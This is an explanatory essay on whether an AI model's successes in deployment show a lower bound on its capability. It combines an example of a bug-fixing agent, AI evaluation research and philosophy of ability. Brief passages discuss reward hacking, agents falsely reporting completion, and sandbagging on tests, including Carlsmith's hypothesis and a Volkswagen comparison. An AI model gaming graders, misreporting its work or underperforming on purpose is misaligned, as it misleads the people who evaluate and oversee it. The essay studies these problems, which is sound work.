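# Does success in deployment show at least what an AI model can do?

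## The claim that success shows at least what a model can do

People who build, buy or regulate AI models often judge what a model can do from what it has already done. If a model has written a working program, they conclude that it can write programs of at least that difficulty and may be able to do more. Companies reason this way when they decide how much work to give a model, as do evaluators, who test models for useful or dangerous abilities. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes it as "a commonplace" that tests establish only a lower bound on capability. The idea is mostly right, but it depends on conditions that are easier to meet in a careful test than in ordinary work.

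Suppose a software company gives 100 bug reports to a coding agent, which is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. For 40 of the reports, the agent produces a fix that passes the company's automated tests, and a human reviewer accepts it. For the other 60, the tests fail, the reviewer rejects the fix, or the agent stops without producing one. What can the company conclude about the agent?

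### The terms, applied to the example

*Performance* is what an observer sees a model do on a given occasion or set of tasks. Here it is 40 accepted fixes out of 100. *Capability* is what the model can do under stated conditions, whether or not it is doing it now. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) stresses that evaluators see only performance and have to infer capability from it. A capability claim has to include the conditions because the same agent might fix 55 of the bugs with a longer time limit. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real settings, also includes conditions in its definition of capabilities, and adds that the model must perform the task reliably. By that definition, fixing a bug once in twenty attempts does not show that the agent is capable of fixing it, though it would without the reliability requirement if the stated conditions allowed twenty attempts.

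*Deployment* is the use of a model for real work, inside or outside the company that made it, as opposed to a test. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also counts systematic assessments after deployment as evaluations, but ordinary use is not systematic. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that not every deployment of an agent is an evaluation, because its purpose may be to ship fixes rather than to characterise the agent. The company in the example wanted its bugs fixed. It did not pick the 100 reports to span a range of difficulty or check the fixes more closely than the business required.

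The *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and harness together, according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Elicitation* is the effort to get a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. In the bug-fixing example, it might be one standard prompt and one attempt per bug. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is really a claim about one testing configuration. A *grader* is whatever decides that a task is complete. The example has two, the test suite and the reviewer. In other deployments, the grader may be another model, or a customer if the task counts as complete once they stop complaining.

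A *lower bound* is a level that the capability meets or exceeds, such as "with this harness and this prompt, the agent can fix at least 40 of these 100 bugs". An *upper bound* is a level that the capability does not exceed, such as "with this harness, no prompt would get it past 50". Kapoor and colleagues use "upper bound" differently, for the best result that an agent reaches under favourable conditions. Under the definitions here, that result is a lower bound, because the agent achieved it and a better result may still be possible.

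### Four premises

To get from 40 accepted fixes to a statement about capability, the company needs four premises.

1. *The task is really complete.* This is false if the tests never run the faulty code and the reviewer only skims the change, so that the bug outlives its accepted fix. It is also false in cases of reward hacking, where an agent gets the grader's approval by exploiting the grader's flaws. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, use the name "outcome validity" for the corresponding condition on a test: a positive grade has to mean that the task succeeded. The agent's own report is no substitute for a grade. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) defines "false success" as a claim of completion that the actual state of the system contradicts.
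2. *The model did it.* This is false if an engineer reworked the patch before review, or if the bug report already contained the corrected line. Where people may step in, Kapoor and colleagues warn, the agent's accomplishment and the human contribution are hard to separate. The claim also has to settle what "the model" is. Mahran distinguishes the bare model from the deployed system, which includes the prompt, the tools and the harness, and the 40 fixes are in the first place evidence about the system.
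3. *The success was neither a fluke nor a selected case.* This is false if an unstable test happened to pass that day, or if the company ran the agent on 1,000 reports and mentions only its best 100. When the chance of success is low, Kapoor and colleagues note, a single success shows that the task is feasible and says little about a typical attempt.
4. *The task stands for the capability that the claim names.* "The agent can fix bugs in commercial software" is false, or at least unsupported, if all 40 were typing errors in one tidy program. Zhu and colleagues require "task validity": an agent should be able to solve the task if and only if it has the capability in question. An agent with internet access may have found the published fix for one particular bug, which is hard to tell apart from skill at the whole class.

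The more general the company's claim, the more it depends on the fourth premise. If the company claims only that this agent could fix this bug on this occasion, the premise is trivially true, but the claim is of little use to anyone planning next month's work. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) discusses a further complication for anyone reusing a set of tasks, which is whether success continues to require the intended capability across agents and repeated runs. One agent may fix a bug without using a shortcut that the tests allow. Its success is then good evidence of its capability, but a later agent might pass the same tests by taking the shortcut.

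### How strong the claim is

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) state the inference unusually strongly in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, and much of their paper is about what testing cannot do. But they hold that when a system completes a task, "this conclusively establishes the presence of those capabilities", so its demonstrated capabilities form a lower bound on what it can do. They conclude that security measures must at least guard against what a system has already shown, and that how much further the measures need to go remains unknown.

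"Conclusively" is right on a narrow reading. If the agent did fix a bug, then fixing that bug was possible for it in those circumstances, and no later failure changes that. But one of their examples, a system identifying "a class of cybersecurity vulnerabilities", goes further, because an evaluator sees the system find only particular vulnerabilities. Generalising from these to the class requires the fourth premise.

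Barnett and Thiergart caution that it is unclear "how much a capability displayed in one context will translate into another". They explain that if a system answers 60% of the questions on a standardised cybersecurity test, one can predict a similar score on other questions from the same set, but real tasks do not come from a standardised set. They worry mainly that a system may show more capability in real use than it did on the test, because the test tasks were too narrow or because an open setting allows approaches that the evaluators never tried.

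Success in deployment can also overstate what a model can do. The 40 fixes come from one company's code, tests and bug reports. A second company that expects 40 out of 100 from the same agent is assuming that its own bugs are similar. Barnett and Thiergart are also writing about evaluations, where somebody designed the task and the check in order to learn something. In deployment, the check is whatever the business already needed, so it is harder to claim that a success "conclusively" shows what the model can do.

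*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) appears to take the opposite position, arguing that completing a single test does not establish a capacity and failing it does not prove that the capacity is absent. The background is the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on a particular occasion under particular constraints. Much of the disagreement is about the words "capability" and "capacity". A capability in the narrow sense is something the system has demonstrably done, while a capacity in Chomsky's sense would produce the right result over many occasions, so one result is weak evidence for it.

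The modest version of the claim also has a mathematical form. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, order tests by the level of danger $y$ that each can detect, and write $M(y) = 1$ when the tests show that a system reaches level $y$. Their estimate of what the system can do is the highest level at which it passed:

$$\hat{y} = \sup\{\,y : M(y) = 1\,\}$$

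For the coding agent, the estimate $\hat{y}$ would be the difficulty of the hardest bug, out of the 100, that has an accepted fix. This is a lower bound on the system's true level, $y_t$, under the model's assumption that any test above $y_t$ automatically fails. A single false pass on a hard enough bug can make $\hat{y}$ exceed $y_t$, even if the other 39 accepted fixes are sound, because the estimate depends only on the hardest one.

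### Why success and failure are unequal evidence

A genuine success shows that there is at least one way to reach the result. To show that a model can't reach it, a failure would have to rule out every way, and it rarely does. Of the 60 bugs without an accepted fix, some may have been reported too vaguely to act on. For others, the agent may have had no access to the database where the fault appeared, or the reviewer may have disliked the style of a correct fix. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026), a paper about a benchmark of tasks for agents, lists similar reasons why no agent passes a task: the task may be underspecified, the reference solution broken, the environment unreliable or the verifier faulty. Under the rule in *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a failure supports the claim that a model lacks an ability only when no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible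 with the model having that ability.

Removing such obstacles still does not establish what a model cannot do. Barnett and Thiergart argue that there is no principled way to tell whether anyone has elicited a model's capabilities in the best way. More training, a different harness or a new way of interacting with the model could let it succeed where it now fails. They therefore deny that evaluations can establish any upper bound on a model's capabilities.

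Mahran gives a more basic reason for the asymmetry, which is that distinctions are easy to discard but hard to invent. Suppose two bugs look alike but need different fixes. An agent that can tell them apart can still treat them the same, and will then look weaker than it is. An agent that can't tell them apart has to treat them the same, barring luck, so it gets at least one wrong, and a grader that can detect the difference will catch the mistake. An agent can therefore hide this kind of ability from such a grader but can't fake it. If the grader can't tell a real fix from an apparent one, an agent without the skill passes too. Telling the bugs apart is also necessary for fixing them but not sufficient.

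Failure can still be evidence of inability. If skilled people spend months trying to get the agent to fix the remaining 60 bugs, with several harnesses and a generous budget, and it still fixes none of them, inability becomes a more plausible explanation than it was after one attempt at each bug.

### The stronger claim

People easily confuse the modest claim that success gives a lower bound with the stronger claim that, where incentives are strong, success is close to the maximum. For the coding agent, the modest claim implies that it could make at least 40 fixes. The stronger claim implies that it could make only about 40, because if 70 had been within reach, somebody who stood to profit from them would have got them. The stronger claim therefore sets an approximate upper bound. It rests on the 60 failures, and it also assumes that people tried hard enough for those failures to be evidence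 of what the model can't do.

The model of Bova and colleagues helps to locate the difference. They write $r(u)$ for the sensitivity of the tests at level $u$, and derive the probability that the estimate comes out at or below a given value:

$$F(\hat{y}) = \exp\left(-\int_{\hat{y}}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

If $r$ is a constant $k$, the estimate falls short of the true level by about $1/k$ on average, as long as the true level is well above the bottom of the scale. The modest claim holds whatever $k$ is, but the stronger claim holds only if $r$ is large just below the true level. In the example, the company would have to keep giving the agent bugs at the edge of its ability, in a way that brings that ability out.

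Developers sometimes reason this way. In a risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. According to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, the company based this judgement primarily on a survey of its own staff, because the model had saturated most of the tests of autonomy. Staff who work with a model are well placed to report what it has done for them, but inferring what it cannot do from their reports requires something like the stronger claim.

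Joe Carlsmith considers a related claim in *The "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis*. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's capability. His hypothesis is that, with rare exceptions, if a model that is not wildly superhuman can do a task and people can check whether it has succeeded, they can get the model to do the task with existing training techniques. One argument for this is that the model already has the knowledge and the check supplies a training signal. One argument against it is that training has nothing to reward if nobody knows how to do the task and the model never produces a successful attempt. Carlsmith writes that he is unsure whether the hypothesis is true. Even if it is, it applies to people who train the model, and the company with the bug reports may only be writing prompts.

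### On whom the incentives act

Deployment incentives are the rewards and penalties that affect people when a model is deployed, and the model itself through training or instructions. Not all of them encourage the model's best performance.

The developer sells the model, so it has reason to train for tasks such as bug fixing and to publicise the best cases. It can also have reason to want the model to do badly on a safety test, if revealing a dangerous ability would delay the model's release. *An introduction to AI sandbagging* compares this with Volkswagen, which fitted millions of diesel cars with devices that lowered emissions only during tests.

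The user, here the software company, wants bugs fixed cheaply. It will improve its prompts and harness only as long as that costs less than having an engineer fix the bugs. This gives it a reason to get adequate performance from the model, which may be well below the best the model can do.

The reviewer may accept a doubtful fix because other work is waiting, or reject a good one for fear of being blamed for an outage. Either decision can move the count away from 40 without any change in the agent.

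A model's incentives come from its training and its instructions rather than from a salary or customers. In training, a reward signal strengthens whatever behaviour earned high grades, so it favours working fixes only to the extent that the graders recognised them. In use, the instructions limit what the agent delivers. If the prompt requires the smallest possible change, or forbids edits to the payment code, the agent will leave unfixed some bugs that the same model could have fixed under a different prompt.

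## Whether doing something proves the ability to do it

Treating a success as a lower bound on capability assumes that anyone who has done something was able to do it. Philosophers who write about human agents dispute this assumption. A golfer who sinks a putt seems, just by sinking it, to show that he was able to, but a small child who throws a dart and happens to hit the bullseye doesn't seem to show that she was able to hit it, even though both did what they were trying to do.

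### The principle

Mandelkern (2023), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, gives the name Success to the principle that if a person tries to do something and does it, then she is able to do it. In symbols:

$$\mathrm{try}(S,\varphi)\wedge\varphi(S)\models A_S\varphi$$

Here $S$ is the person, $\varphi$ is the action, and $A_S\varphi$ means "$S$ is able to $\varphi$". $\models$ means that the right side must be true whenever the left side is. In *Does Success Entail Ability?*, Boylan discusses a slightly stronger version that doesn't require trying. He quotes J. L. Austin, whose lecture *Ifs and Cans* (1956) started much of the modern debate. Austin held that if a golfer sinks a putt, it follows that he has the ability to do it, "according to ordinary English".

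The principle is about *specific ability*, the ability to do a thing on one particular occasion. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), a trained tennis player standing at the service line with a ball and a racquet has the specific ability to serve. An equally trained player who is miles from any court and has no racquet lacks the specific ability but still has the *general ability* to serve.

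Boylan finds two points in the principle's favour in the way people talk. After a lucky throw, people naturally reason "I hit the bullseye on that throw, so I was able to hit it". "I can't hit the bullseye on this shot, but I will" sounds absurd. The second point comes very close to the principle itself, because "if I can't, I won't" is the contrapositive of "if I will, I can", and in ordinary two-valued logic a rule is equivalent to its contrapositive.

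The first point is weaker than it looks because, in English, "was able to" can mean much the same as "did". On one reading, "Ginger was able to make the shot" means only that Ginger made it, an observation Mandelkern credits to the linguist Rajesh Bhatt. On that reading, the step from "I hit it" to "I was able to hit it" is trivial and shows little about ability.

### What would happen on trying

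The principle also follows from the *conditional analysis* of ability, which goes back to David Hume in 1748 and holds that a person can do a thing if and only if she would do it if she tried. This gets many ordinary cases right. For example, a swallow would fly if it tried, but a penguin wouldn't. A professor in the middle of a lecture can take off her shoes and leave the room because she would manage it if she tried, even though she is extremely unlikely to do it.

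To get from a success to an ability under this analysis takes four steps:

1. The golfer tries to sink the putt, and he sinks it.
2. When two statements are both true, the conditional that leads from one to the other is true as well. Logicians call this rule And-to-If.
3. So it is true that if the golfer tries to sink the putt, he sinks it.
4. According to the conditional analysis, that is all it takes to be able to sink the putt. So he is able to sink it.

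The argument depends mainly on step 2. One reason to accept it comes from Robert Stalnaker's theory of conditionals, on which "if A, then B" is true when, of the possible situations where A holds, the one most like the actual situation is one where B holds too. If the golfer actually tries, that situation is the actual one, and he sinks the putt in it. This reasoning does not depend on his skill, his luck or whether he could repeat the putt. Philosophers disagree about much to do with conditionals, but Mandelkern reports that most of them accept And-to-If.

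The same reasoning applies to failure. When a good golfer tries an easy putt and misses, it is false that she sinks it if she tries, so the analysis implies that she was unable to sink it. Many people find this hard to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers the defence that she lacked the specific ability on that stroke but still has the general ability to sink putts like it. If so, a single attempt, whether it succeeds or fails, shows whether someone had the specific ability on that occasion, but not whether they have the general one.

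Other counterexamples are more serious. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a man with a pathological horror of small red sweets. If he chose to take one, he would, but he can't bring himself to choose, so he seems unable to take one even though the conditional is true. People can also do some things only when they aren't trying to. David can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but if he tries to, he will start paying attention to his breathing and it will stop being normal.

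In 2017, Mandelkern, Ginger Schultheis and Boylan proposed a repair, the *act conditional analysis*. It says that a person can do something if she would do it by trying some action available to her. David can breathe normally because he would do so if he tried to play the piano for a while. The verdict on Lehrer's case depends on whether taking a sweet is an "available" action for the frightened man, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the proposal does not explain what makes an action available. Boylan proves that success still guarantees ability under the repaired analysis as long as the person was trying to do something available to her, even if it was not the thing she succeeded in doing.

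### Flukes and control

Many philosophers reject the principle because they think ability requires control. Mandelkern presents their case through Susie, an ordinary five-year-old who throws darts wildly. Before a throw, she says that she is able to hit the bullseye. Hardly anyone would agree, even though one of her earlier darts once landed there. Suppose this dart lands there too. According to the principle, she was able to hit the bullseye on this throw, but she never had control over where the dart went.

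Anthony Kenny made the objection famous in 1975 with two examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. In one, a hopeless darts player hits the bull once in a lifetime and can't repeat it, "because he does not have the ability to hit the bull". Since Kenny's complaint is that the player can't repeat the throw, the example is most naturally read as being about general ability, and defenders of the principle don't dispute that the player lacks that.

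His other example is harder to answer. Kenny says that, given a pack of cards, he can pick out a card that is either black or red on request, but he can't pick out a red one on request, or a black one. Mandelkern adapts this to a single occasion. Alice will draw a card at random from a shuffled, face-down deck at 3 pm. She needs a heart or a club to win, so she tries to draw a red card and also tries to draw a black one. If the card is red, she has tried to draw a red card and succeeded, so by the principle she can draw a red card at 3 pm. If it is black, the same reasoning shows that she can draw a black card at 3 pm. The card must be red or black, so at least one of these claims is true before she draws. Kenny would say that both are false, because the colour isn't up to her.

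Control theorists disagree about the role control plays in ability. Melissa Fusco holds that a person is able to do something only if, in some possible course of events, her own powers guarantee that she does it. Malte Willer requires only a good chance of success if she tries. A third proposal, which Mandelkern draws from work by Paolo Santorio, is that ability claims presuppose control, much as "she has quit drinking" presupposes that she used to drink. Someone who knows that Susie has no control could then neither assert nor deny that she is able to hit the bullseye. That would explain, without the principle, why "she might hit it, but she can't" sounds wrong. This alternative explanation removes some of the support that the principle gets from the way people talk.

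### Boylan's middle position

Boylan rejects the principle but tries to keep what made it attractive. His main example is a fairly bad darts player who never misses the board, but often hits the bottom half when he aims for the top and the top half when he aims for the bottom. Before he throws, he knows that he will hit one half or the other, but he is not entitled to say that he can hit the top, or to say that he can hit the bottom. If success entailed ability, one of those claims would have to be true, by the same argument as with Alice's cards.

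Boylan then divides the board into a million numbered regions. The dart is sure to land in at least one of them, so if the principle holds, there is one particular region that this player can hit on this throw. Claiming this would be "an incredible boast" from someone who can't reliably hit a chosen half of the board.

It is difficult to give up the principle while keeping its contrapositive, "if I can't, I won't". Boylan does this by allowing statements to be indeterminate, meaning neither true nor false. An inference is valid if it never leads from a true premise to a conclusion that isn't true. With this third value, an inference can be invalid because its premise can be true when its conclusion is indeterminate, even though its contrapositive is valid.

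The indeterminacy comes from the old idea that the past is settled and the future is partly open. In Boylan's version of Aristotle's sea battle example, a ruler will toss a coin to decide whether to fight tomorrow, so nothing today settles whether there will be a battle. Boylan counts "I can hit the bullseye on this throw" as true if some action open to the thrower settles that the dart hits the bullseye, false if every action open to her settles that it doesn't, and indeterminate otherwise. The sentence is therefore true for an expert with a dependable shot, false for someone so bad that every throw misses the board, and indeterminate for a player who could deliberately miss but has no sure way to hit.

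Suppose the bad player's dart is going to land in the top half. Before the throw, neither aiming high nor aiming low settles that it will land there. "I can hit the top half" is therefore indeterminate, so his future success doesn't show that he has the ability now. Once the dart has landed, it is settled that he hit the top half by a particular action, such as aiming at the top, so "I was able to hit the top half" is true. Past success therefore shows past ability, even though the player's skill was the same before and after the throw.

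The principle "If I can't, I won't" also holds. If it is true that Susie can't hit the bullseye, then everything she might do settles that she misses, and she is bound to do one of those things. So when someone succeeds at something, the claim that they could do it was not false beforehand, but at worst indeterminate.

One might object that this requires too much control. A man tells his partner "I can pick you up from work", though nothing he does can guarantee that the car won't break down on the way. Boylan answers that in an ordinary conversation the speakers assume the car will work, so a breakdown is not among the possibilities that count. The reply is plausible, but it means the amount of control needed for ability depends on which mishaps the speakers are ignoring.

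### The chance that someone is able

Mandelkern finds the control view appealing, but judgements of probability convinced him it is wrong. Suppose that Susie hits the bullseye about once in every thousand throws, and that she is going to throw at 3 pm. He thinks the natural judgement is that there is a 0.1% chance she will be able to hit the bullseye then. If ability required control, the chance should be zero, because we are sure that she has no control over where the dart goes. If ability meant only that a hit is possible, the chance should be close to 100%, because we are sure that a hit is possible. The conditional analysis gives the natural answer, because the chance that she hits the bullseye if she tries is 0.1%.

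One worry is that people asked for the chance that Susie can hit the bullseye instead give the chance that she *will*. To separate the two, Mandelkern supposes that there is only a 50% chance that Susie throws at all. The chance that she will hit the bullseye then drops to 0.05%, but the chance that she can hit it still seems to be 0.1%. Similarly, suppose that Ginger, a basketball player, makes 10% of her free throws and has a 20% chance of being picked to take one. The chance that she will make the shot is 2%, but a coach who asks "What's the chance that Ginger can make this shot?" should be told 10%.

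In all these cases, the probability of being able equals the probability of succeeding given that one tries. It can never be lower than the probability of trying and succeeding:

$$P(A_S\varphi)=P(\varphi(S)\mid \mathrm{try}(S,\varphi))=\frac{P(\mathrm{try}(S,\varphi)\wedge\varphi(S))}{P(\mathrm{try}(S,\varphi))}\;\geq\;P(\mathrm{try}(S,\varphi)\wedge\varphi(S))$$

For Susie, the fraction is 0.05% divided by 50%, which is 0.1%. If one statement entails another, the second is at least as probable as the first, so we would expect this pattern if trying and succeeding entailed being able. The pattern supports the principle indirectly but doesn't prove it.

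Mandelkern also uses probabilities to answer Kenny. If "Alice can draw a red card at 3 pm" were false because she lacks control, its probability would be zero, but most people would put it at one half. He argues that one of the two claims about Alice is true, but nobody knows which, so nobody is entitled to assert either.

He thinks the same goes for Boylan's player. Suppose the man hits the half he aims for 60% of the time. Then there is a 60% chance that he can hit the top half and a 60% chance that he can hit the bottom half. These add up to more than 100% because he may be able to do both. With a million regions, the chance that he can hit any given one is tiny. "There is a certain point that I can hit" may then sound like a boast only because people don't usually say such a thing unless they could name the point. Mandelkern allows that a person may need to know that she has control before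 she can properly *assert* that she will be able to do something, even if the claim can be true without control.

Boylan's own view seems to give "Susie can hit the bullseye" a probability of zero before she throws, because it treats the claim as indeterminate and therefore certainly not true. He could reply that people give "the coin will land heads" a probability of one half, even if nothing yet settles how it will land. If an unsettled claim about the future can have a probability above zero, an unsettled claim about ability presumably can too.

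The evidence is fairly thin. It consists of Mandelkern's own intuitions, some informal polling, and one informant each for Hindi and French, languages whose verb forms help to keep "was able to" apart from "did". People are also known to reason badly about probability, and Mandelkern runs into this in one of his examples. Ann wants to draw a club and may draw from either of two full decks, but she can't see the cards. On one reading of the act conditional analysis, she is able to draw a club if at least one of the decks would give her one. The chance of that is $1-(3/4)^2=7/16$, but most people put the chance that she is able to draw a club at 1/4. Mandelkern suspects that people handle such complicated conditionals badly, and he may be right. Still, the argument against control depends on trusting judgements of the same general kind.

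The dispute matters much less for successes that have already happened. Once Susie's dart is in the bullseye, Mandelkern and Boylan agree that she was able to hit it on that throw. They disagree about whether this claim was already true the moment before, as Mandelkern thinks, or indeterminate, as Boylan thinks. Only someone who holds that an ability claim is true only if the agent has control, as Fusco does, has to say that Susie hit the bullseye without having been able to.

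### What one success leaves open

Some of the disagreement may come from using "ability" to mean several things. Mele (2003), in *Agents' abilities*, separates a *simple ability* to do something from an ability to do it *intentionally*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his distinction, people have the simple ability to do whatever they actually do. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six in this sense. An intentional ability requires some control over the result, which she did not have. Susie's lucky throw shows that she had a simple ability to hit the bullseye on that occasion, but not an intentional one. Mele adds a third, more reliable kind of ability, which he connects with promising. Susie would need much more than one lucky throw before she could sensibly promise her father a bullseye.

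In *Ability, control, and chance*, Schwarz (2021) also distinguishes two senses of "can", but he explains the stronger one in terms of knowledge. Cyril doesn't know the first ten digits of pi. In the weaker sense he can recite them, because he can say each of the words "three", "one", "four" and so on. In the stronger sense he can't, because he doesn't know which words to say. Likewise, Schwarz can beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen in the weaker sense, because there is a series of moves that would win. He holds that the weaker sense requires no control. His example is Usain Bolt, who could run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds even though he managed it only under very particular conditions and had little control over the exact time.

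Schwarz is less sure about cases of real chance. Suppose that Bob could press a button that launches a dart in a truly random direction, but he doesn't press it. Schwarz's theory implies that Bob was able to hit the bullseye, and Schwarz worries that this is wrong. His doubt is about a case where Bob never hits the bullseye. If Bob had pressed the button and the dart had hit, the theory would still imply that he was able to hit the bullseye, and the actual hit would support that answer.

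The principle does not extend to general ability. Mandelkern, who defends it for specific abilities, expects everyone to agree on this, because doing something once "obviously doesn't show that you can do it in general". He also thinks it very plausible that general ability does involve control. So the two camps can agree that Susie lacks the general ability to hit bullseyes, whether or not she was able to hit one at 3 pm.

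A general ability takes more to establish because it covers occasions that haven't happened. On Romy Jaster's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, a person has an ability if she succeeds in enough of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do the thing. A single success is only one of those situations, so it doesn't show how often she would succeed in the others or which situations are relevant. Simon Kittle points out that general abilities vary in how wide a range of circumstances they cover. One tennis player may be able to serve in almost any weather, and another only on a good court with little wind and no distractions. Both have a general ability to serve, and an onlooker couldn't tell from a single ace on a calm day which of the two she was watching.

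A success can still be *evidence* of a general ability that it doesn't prove. Boylan gives the example of a stranger who runs into the sea with a surfboard as a great wave rises, and who may be a great surfer or a fool. If he rides the wave to shore, an onlooker has some reason to think he surfs well, but further information can overturn that inference. Someone who has watched him fall off every other wave that week can say without contradiction that he is a terrible surfer who was able to ride that one. A record of successes therefore helps predict what a person will do next only if it supports a claim of general ability that specifies the range of circumstances and the required rate of success.

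## What it means for a model to have a capability

The claim that an AI agent can fix bugs is a claim about its general ability. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, complain that people who test models rarely say what such a claim means. The two philosophers adapt the conditional analysis of human ability and propose that, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to "try".

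### Reliable success

Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. A single verdict shows little, because he could have guessed right by luck or gone wrong because the room was dark. Even a long run of correct verdicts can mislead, because Kevin may have seen all of these vases before, with their labels, or may be picking out the most battered vases in a collection where those happen to be the forgeries. A good definition of capability therefore has to require reliability, allow for abilities that don't show, and discount success by coincidence.

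A machine can also give a correct answer by chance. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks each piece of text at random. UNIFORM has some chance of printing any correct answer that a language model gives. They argue that if it does, it was able to only in the sense that the circumstances allowed it, and that very few claims of ability are true of UNIFORM in the sense that matters to evaluators.

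To check a claim about a capability, an evaluator first has to *operationalise* it, which means deciding what will count as doing the task. The evaluator chooses queries, which are particular occasions for doing the task, and a success condition for each. For two-digit addition, the queries might be pairs of two-digit numbers, and an answer would succeed if it equals their sum. Poorly chosen queries weaken the result. If Kevin sees only vases from the Yuan dynasty, his verdicts are evidence about Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. Real work has the advantage that its tasks are the ones the user cares about, but they may be unlike other users' tasks.

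*Background conditions* are the other features of the situation that can affect the result. For Kevin, these include the lighting, how long he gets with each vase and whether he may pick it up. For a language model, they include the prompt. "What is 23 + 34?" and "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" contain the same query, but a model may do better with one than with the other.

In full, the definition says that a model can do a task if there is at least one set of background conditions in which the following holds reliably across queries: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is an attempt at the task, then the output succeeds. In symbols:

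$$\exists B\;\;\mathrm{Reliably}_q\,\big[\mathrm{Try}(M,q,B)\rightarrow\mathrm{Succeed}(M,q,B)\big]$$

Here $M$ is the model, $B$ is a set of background conditions and $q$ is a query. The definition sets no numerical threshold for "reliably". Harding and Sharadin let the threshold depend on the capability, since a model that produces hate speech in even one situation may be a concern.

### Trying without intentions

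A language model may have no intentions, and Harding and Sharadin don't want their account to depend on whether it has any. They offer a test that looks only at behaviour. An output counts as an attempt at a task if it meets two conditions:

1. It changes when someone changes the input in a way that matters to the task.
2. It stays the same when someone changes the input in a way that doesn't matter to the task.

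Suppose a model answers "57" when a user asks for 23 + 34. If it is trying to add, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. Suppose instead that the user first tells the model to output 57 in response to any question. The answer is still correct, but it would remain 57 if 23 became 24, so the model isn't trying to add. If the user asks for a random number between 50 and 60, the model may happen to produce 57, but rewording the request would probably change the number, so the model isn't trying to add in this case either.

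A model can attempt a task without succeeding at it. Suppose a model's answers to addition problems are always one too low, so that it gives 56 for 23 + 34 and 57 for 24 + 34. Its answers depend on the numbers and not on the wording, so it passes the test for trying to add, even though every answer is wrong.

Under this account, an evaluator discards every output that isn't an attempt at the task and measures how often the rest succeed. The conclusion becomes less reliable as more outputs are discarded. The procedure also separates two ways a prompt can help. Adding a few solved examples can get a model to attempt the right task, while asking it to reason step by step makes an attempt more likely to succeed.

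The test is harder to apply to complicated work. An evaluator could move the fault in a program and check that the agent's patch changes, then rename some variables and check that it doesn't. But two correct patches rarely match character for character, so the evaluator has to decide when they count as the same output. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge related problems. In translation, for instance, almost any change to the input may matter to the task, which leaves little to test under the second condition. Evaluators also can't use behaviour to distinguish two capabilities that would always produce the same outputs, so they may have to look at the computation inside the model.

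On this account, a model that refuses a request may still be able to fulfil it. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of training that rewards the answers people prefer, to stop a model from producing hate speech. Harding and Sharadin think this mostly leaves the capability in place and makes the model try less often. They point out that the training changes the model relatively little, that a small amount of further training undoes it, and that the right prompt can get around it.

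The case is harder if the training works so well that no prompt could ever get the model to try to produce hate speech. It might still be true that the model would produce it if it tried, but most people would say that it had lost the ability. The man who can't bring himself to choose a red sweet raises the same problem for human ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest a similar fix, requiring that some action leading to the result be practically available to the model. They would measure availability by how likely the model is to take that action.

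### Where the model ends

At the core of a language model is a function that takes a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a score to every token that could come next:

$$p_\theta:(x_1,\dots,x_n)\mapsto z\in\mathbb{R}^{|V|}$$

The $x$s are the input tokens, $\theta$ the model's parameters, $V$ its vocabulary, and $z$ the list of scores. To read a bug report or write a patch, this function needs a tokenizer to turn text into tokens, a sampling procedure to choose the next token from the scores, and a harness to run the resulting commands and return their output.

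Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the core function and treat everything else as background conditions. Their main reason is that researchers routinely change the prompt, the sampling or even the tokenizer, and still describe the results as results about the same model. One group, for example, substantially improved language models' scores on a set of abstract reasoning puzzles by changing how the puzzles were converted into tokens. It would be odd to say that this gave the models a new ability to reason.

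They admit that the boundary is largely a convention. As a general rule, they count a feature as part of the model to the extent that evaluators hold it fixed in every evaluation, and as a condition if evaluators vary it. They add that scaffolding can become complex enough to amount to a new architecture, and so a new model, but they don't say how complex it has to be.

Where we draw the boundary of the system affects what has the capability. If a developer adds a filter that blocks every harmful output before a user sees it, the filtered system can't produce such outputs, but the model inside it still can. Conversely, a system may succeed because of something in the harness that the model lacks. A claim about what a model can do "with this harness" fixes $B$, while Harding and Sharadin's definition requires only that some suitable $B$ exist.

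### Other definitions

A simpler definition is that a model has a capability if *some prompt* would make it succeed. Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners assume something like this, usually adding that the success must be reliable. But if the prompt contains a finished proof and an instruction to copy it, almost any language model can prove the theorem by this definition. Requiring the model to try to prove the theorem excludes this case, because the model is only trying to copy text.

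Another definition is that a model has a capability if a small amount of fine-tuning (further training) would make it succeed. This covers models that have learned to do a task but don't respond well to prompts. Harding and Sharadin treat such fine-tuning as indirect evidence of a capability. If success takes very little computing power compared with the original training, the original model probably had the ability already.

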